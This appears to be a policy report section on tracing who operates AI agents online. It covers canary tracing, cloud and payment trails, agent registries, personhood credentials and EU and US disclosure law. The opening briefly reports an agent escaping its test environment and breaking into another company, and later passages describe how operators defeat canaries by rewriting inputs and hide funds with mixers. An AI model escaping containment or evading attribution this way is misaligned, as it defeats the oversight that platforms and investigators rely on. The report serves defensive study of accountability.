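Suppose an AI-run account on X is defrauding its followers. X doesn't know which AI company supplies the model, and the AI company doesn't know which of its many sessions belongs to the account. Something similar happened in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its test, but nobody knew these were the same event until the two investigations connected.

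*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster way to make the connection. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive piece of content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The simplest canary is an invented reference code in a reply to the account. The investigators note when the agent reads the code and ask AI companies to search their logs from that short period. The companies can then trace the session that contains the code to the customer.

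In tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, the researchers recovered every code they had put into a conversation. But an operator who expects such codes can have another program rephrase everything before the agent reads it. For these cases, the researchers hide the canary in the meaning of the content. They secretly choose five properties, such as a particular topic and tone, and count a conversation as a match if it has at least three of them. (For web pages and hacking tests, they require four.)

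| Where the agent met the canary | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking tests | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The first row is the most relevant to social media, and targeted rewriting was very effective there. However, the operator has to know every property that investigators might use. In a test with nine properties, the rewriting removed about 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers from the messages the agent reads, which would make it worse at selling. The search still found 84.7 per cent of the marked conversations.

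As with bot detectors, a low error rate can still implicate many innocent people. Among 10,000 innocent conversations, a 1.5 per cent error rate would produce 150 false matches. Requiring a match on a second, independent canary would cut that to about two, and would still find the right conversation 93 per cent of the time when the operator wasn't evading detection.

Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and legal requests, but they doubt that this can keep up with the number of incidents agents will cause. Their own method needs AI companies to accept search requests. It also needs rules about who may make them, because a government could use the same search to identify the owner of an account that criticises it.

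### Cloud hosts and private machines

An agent's own program often runs on a server that the operator rents from a cloud company. The company has the customer's billing details, the internet addresses that connect to the server and a record of how much computing power it uses. It can switch the server off within minutes. But it doesn't normally monitor what customers' programs do, and if the operator rents the agent's model elsewhere, the agent's program uses so little computing power that it looks like any other small program.

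Qu and colleagues suggest that hosts watch for unusual patterns of automated purchases and make fully automated sign-ups harder or more expensive. An agent that rented 100 servers in a day would stand out, but one that added a server every 20 days, like the copies in the earlier growth example, probably wouldn't.

Some companies that sell access to models, including OpenRouter and AI/ML API, also take cryptocurrency. The buyer then doesn't need a bank account, but the company can still check their identity, for example by asking for a passport.

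Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), leave a much larger gap. When an operator runs a copy on their own machine, no AI company has logs and no cloud company can switch it off. The platform still has the account's posts and internet address, and the internet provider can see that the machine exchanges encrypted data with the platform, but neither has the operator's instructions. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method.

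Large open models need expensive hardware, so many people who use open models pay a hosting company to run them, and that company can keep logs just as OpenAI or Anthropic can. An operator who wants to avoid all such logs must buy the hardware or accept a smaller model. A smaller model is a real drawback for someone who wants an agent to break into a well-defended network, but it can write posts for 300 accounts that praise a politician. Logs are therefore least likely to help trace fleets that spread propaganda.

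### Following $25 from a follower to a server

Suppose a follower named Ana wants to give $25 to an AI-run account. On a crypto exchange that has checked her passport, she buys 25 stablecoins, tokens that the issuer promises to exchange for a dollar each, and has them sent to the agent's wallet. Over the next month, the wallet receives $600 in stablecoins from Ana and others, which then goes to the operator's account at an exchange. The operator sells the tokens, moves the dollars to a bank and pays the agent's computing bill by card.

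| Step | Public | Available with a legal request | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's exchange pays the agent's wallet | Amount, time and both addresses | Ana's name | Which post persuaded her |
| The wallet pays the operator's exchange | Amount, time and both addresses | Name on the exchange account | Whether the agent or the operator ordered the transfer |
| The operator sells the tokens and withdraws dollars | Nothing | The sale and the bank account | Whether the named customer is acting for someone else |
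| The operator pays for the model and server | Nothing | Card payment, server records and any logs | Whether Ana's $25 or other money paid the bill |

The public transaction record is useful only to someone who has a wallet address to start from. Arkham could list Truth Terminal's tokens because the account had posted its address. Analysts can follow each transfer from a known address and look for addresses they have already linked to an exchange. Exchanges pool their customers' funds, so the public trail stops there, and investigators need the exchange's own records to continue.

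They may then need separate legal requests for the exchange, the bank and the server company, possibly in three countries. If this takes a month, they may learn who paid for the first copy of a spreading agent only after most of the other copies have started running.

Investigators can still act before they identify the operator. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens at an address, and an exchange can freeze a customer's account. A careful operator would try to avoid both by holding other tokens, moving money between blockchains, using a mixing service that combines many people's funds, or borrowing someone else's exchange account. These steps take time and money, and one mistake can permanently link the operator to the funds because the ledger keeps every transfer.

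Since the end of 2024, EU rules have required crypto companies to pass on the sender's and recipient's details when they transfer funds to one another. When a customer sends more than €1,000 to a private wallet, the company must also check whether the wallet belongs to that customer. Ana's gift falls far below that threshold, as would most donations to an AI-run account.

An agent could pay suppliers directly in cryptocurrency, bypassing the operator's exchange and bank, which both know the operator's name. This could also make the agent's spending on computing public, because anyone who had identified the supplier's address could see payments to it from the agent's wallet.

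### Payment systems built for agents

Two newer systems make it easier for agents to pay, but they affect tracing very differently. Coinbase introduced one of them, x402, in 2025. It uses an old web status code, 402, which means "payment required". An agent requests data or computing from a server, and the server replies with the code and a price. The agent sends a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin, and receives what it requested. It doesn't need an account with the seller. The payment appears on a public blockchain, but the seller may not know who owns the wallet.

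With Google's AP2, also from 2025, the user signs a digital mandate that describes what the agent may buy, and the seller and payment company can check the purchase against it. The mandate gives investigators a record of who authorised what, at least if the person used their own identity.

Qu and colleagues mention both systems as examples of how machines might pay without human involvement. A company whose agent orders office supplies would probably prefer AP2, because the mandate limits what the agent can spend if it makes a mistake. x402 would better suit a self-funding agent with no owner. Sellers could narrow the difference between the two systems by requiring a mandate for large purchases of computing, but they would lose some customers to sellers that didn't.

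### Registries that tie agents to people

Meta wanted Moltbook partly for its record of who owned which agent. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes an internal post in which Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, described it as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

The description was generous, since Moltbook did little to check who owned its agents and a leak let outsiders take them over. Even without a leak, a registry only records who signed up an agent, and someone else may control it now.

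A model's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its weights, isn't enough to register an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents running the same version of a model have the same fingerprint. They may have different owners and goals, so each needs its own identifier.

Legal scholars have suggested several forms of registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a survey by Kolt that includes identifiers similar to business registrations, and a proposal by Werbach for several tiers of registration, modelled on company law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents do business through special companies called A-corps. A national registry would list each A-corp's owners and a public key, which is used to check signatures. To buy something, an agent would sign a message with its secret key, and the seller could check the signature against the registry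 in milliseconds.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes putting the registry on a blockchain. The owner first passes an identity check designed to keep personal details private, and software then records the agent under that owner's identifier. This would hide Ana's name from a shop while giving the shop some assurance that the agent's owner had passed an identity check.

A signature proves only that someone has the secret key, and keys can be stolen or lent. The more basic problem is that fraudsters have no reason to register, so a registry would work only if cloud companies, payment firms or platforms refused to serve unregistered agents. That would also hurt students and hobbyists, who may have harmless agents but not want to form a company. A public, searchable registry would expose the owners of satirical or dissident accounts, which is a good reason to reveal names only under a court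 order.

*AI Identity* (2026) reports that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat their own agents as having separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. If ten agents use one key, the log identifies the company but may not show which agent caused the trouble.

The EU's register of AI systems doesn't fill this gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the register records a system and its provider but doesn't connect that record to what the system later does. The register also leaves out agents that fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, as most agents probably do.

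### Credentials that prove someone is a person

Another approach is to let people prove they are human. An issuer would check each applicant once, perhaps with a passport or an eye scan, and give them a personhood credential. When the holder opened an account, their phone would produce a cryptographic proof that they had a valid credential, without revealing which one. Each website would get a different code for the same person. It could use the code to limit them to one account, but two websites couldn't track the person by comparing their lists. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already issues this kind of credential after scanning people's irises.

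The cryptography protects users from websites better than from the issuer, which may hold a passport or a biometric record. A government that ran the only issuer could also refuse credentials to its critics. If large platforms required the credential, people without a passport, a suitable phone or a safe way to visit an office would lose access to much of public life. Several competing issuers would reduce these dangers, but a person could then get a credential from each and open several accounts.

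People could also rent out their credentials. Some of the fake Instagram accounts that NATO's researchers bought cost less than a cent each. An operator who instead rented 400 people's credentials at $5 a month each (an invented price) would spend $2,000 a month. At that rent, much ordinary spam would become unprofitable, but a company like Doublespeed, with $1 million from investors, could afford it.

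A personhood credential also doesn't show who writes the posts. Andy Ayrey could have used his own credential to open Truth Terminal's account and then let the model write the posts. The credential limits how many accounts each person can have, so it might help against fleets of AI-run accounts, but it wouldn't stop a single popular one.

### Disclosure law in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on disclosure. These rules now all apply. They took effect on 2 August 2026, although makers of older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to generated content, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this left the transparency rules unchanged.

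Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who supplies an AI system must design it to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to social media bots and agents. The Commission also expects an agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting, which would help anyone trying to identify its operator. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law noted about an earlier draft of the guidelines. A court might decide that the Commission has gone beyond the Act.

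An approved-post account can avoid this duty if a person properly reviews the AI's replies and sends them. Having someone who could step in isn't enough, so permission the operator gave months ago shouldn't count.

Professional users must separately label deepfakes and AI-written text about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The definition of a deepfake includes images of an invented person if that person could plausibly exist and viewers would take the images as real. Many synthetic influencers seem to meet that definition. Private individuals who post deepfakes as a hobby are exempt, but those who regularly earn money from them are not. The same political video may therefore need a label if a spammer posts it for advertising income but not if an enthusiast posts it for free.

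The duty can apply to operators outside Europe who post deepfakes on the open internet. Open-source AI systems aren't exempt, but people who supply only components are. Someone who assembles an agent from free components may therefore become its legal supplier. Platforms aren't responsible under Article 50 just for distributing the content.

National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Fines that large give known companies a good reason to comply, but they do little to deter anonymous operators until somebody has traced them.

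### American disclosure laws and responsibility for an agent's acts

The United States has no general federal law that requires bots to identify themselves. Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law defines a bot as an account where substantially all the posts or actions don't come from a person, so an operator who approves every post could argue that it doesn't apply. The law puts no duty on platforms.

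Other states have narrower rules. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that consumers might reasonably mistake for a person. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in ads, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. An account like Chloe Davis's, which promotes a massage roller, is an obvious target of the New York law. None of these laws requires operators to reveal their names.

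Because an agent has no legal identity, courts must look for a responsible human or company. An operator who tells an agent to commit fraud is in much the same legal position as one who commits it personally. Cases are harder when an agent does something its operator neither wanted nor expected. The operator may have been careless, or the developer may have sold a defective product. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida judge who in 2025 allowed a lawsuit against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide. But *AI Identity* found no jurisdiction with a liability framework designed for autonomous agents, and noted that the AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions.

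New EU rules on defective products, which treat software as a product, will cover products sold from 9 December 2026. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a follower who bought a worthless token on an agent's advice would have to rely on other laws.

Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal identity, so that an agent could be sued, fined or required to carry insurance. They warn that operators might use this to avoid responsibility by letting an agent with no money take the blame. They would prefer to let courts freeze an agent's funds while keeping the people who enabled or profited from the agent liable. This seems sensible, but someone would still have to find the agent's wallet or those people.

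### Which observers could monitor which threats

In the table, "feasible" means that an observer could find a useful share of cases early enough to act, even if it misses others. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above. Costs are mostly unknown, and the figure for platforms comes from the previous section's invented example with two independent checks.

| Observer | Agent that funds itself and spreads | Fleet under one operator | Misaligned model with supporters | Many ordinary agents | Rough cost |
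|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media platforms | Not feasible: posts don't show whether a person is in charge | Feasible now: shared devices and logins connect accounts, though quiet fleets may escape | Feasible now: protests are public, but their origin may not be | Feasible with new rules: researchers need random samples of accounts | About 280 hours of review per million accounts |
| AI companies | Feasible now for hosted models; not feasible for open models on private machines | Feasible now for hosted models: companies already ban such customers, but each has only part of the evidence | Feasible now for hosted models: conversations could show whether the model suggested a campaign | Feasible with new rules: companies would have to publish comparable figures on agents' work | Unknown; companies already pay for logs and investigators |
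| Cloud hosts | Feasible with new rules: hosts would check customers and report unusual automated purchases | Not feasible: posting needs little computing, and a phone farm may not use a cloud host | Not feasible: a supporter who rents a server looks like any other customer | Feasible with new rules: customers would have to declare their agents | Unknown; mainly identity checks on new customers |
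| Blockchain analysts, exchanges and payment firms | Feasible now if someone knows the wallet; names need a legal request | Feasible now for a known suspect; payments alone rarely reveal a fleet | Not feasible: a protest needs hardly any money | Feasible with new rules: payment firms would have to mark purchases by agents | Public ledgers are free to read; investigators and legal requests are not |
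| Agent registries and personhood credentials | Feasible with new rules, if hosts and payment firms refuse unregistered agents | Feasible with new rules: a limit per person makes fleets dearer, but people can rent out credentials | Not feasible: the supporters are real people | Feasible with new rules: a registry could count the agents whose owners comply | Unknown; issuers might have to check millions of people |
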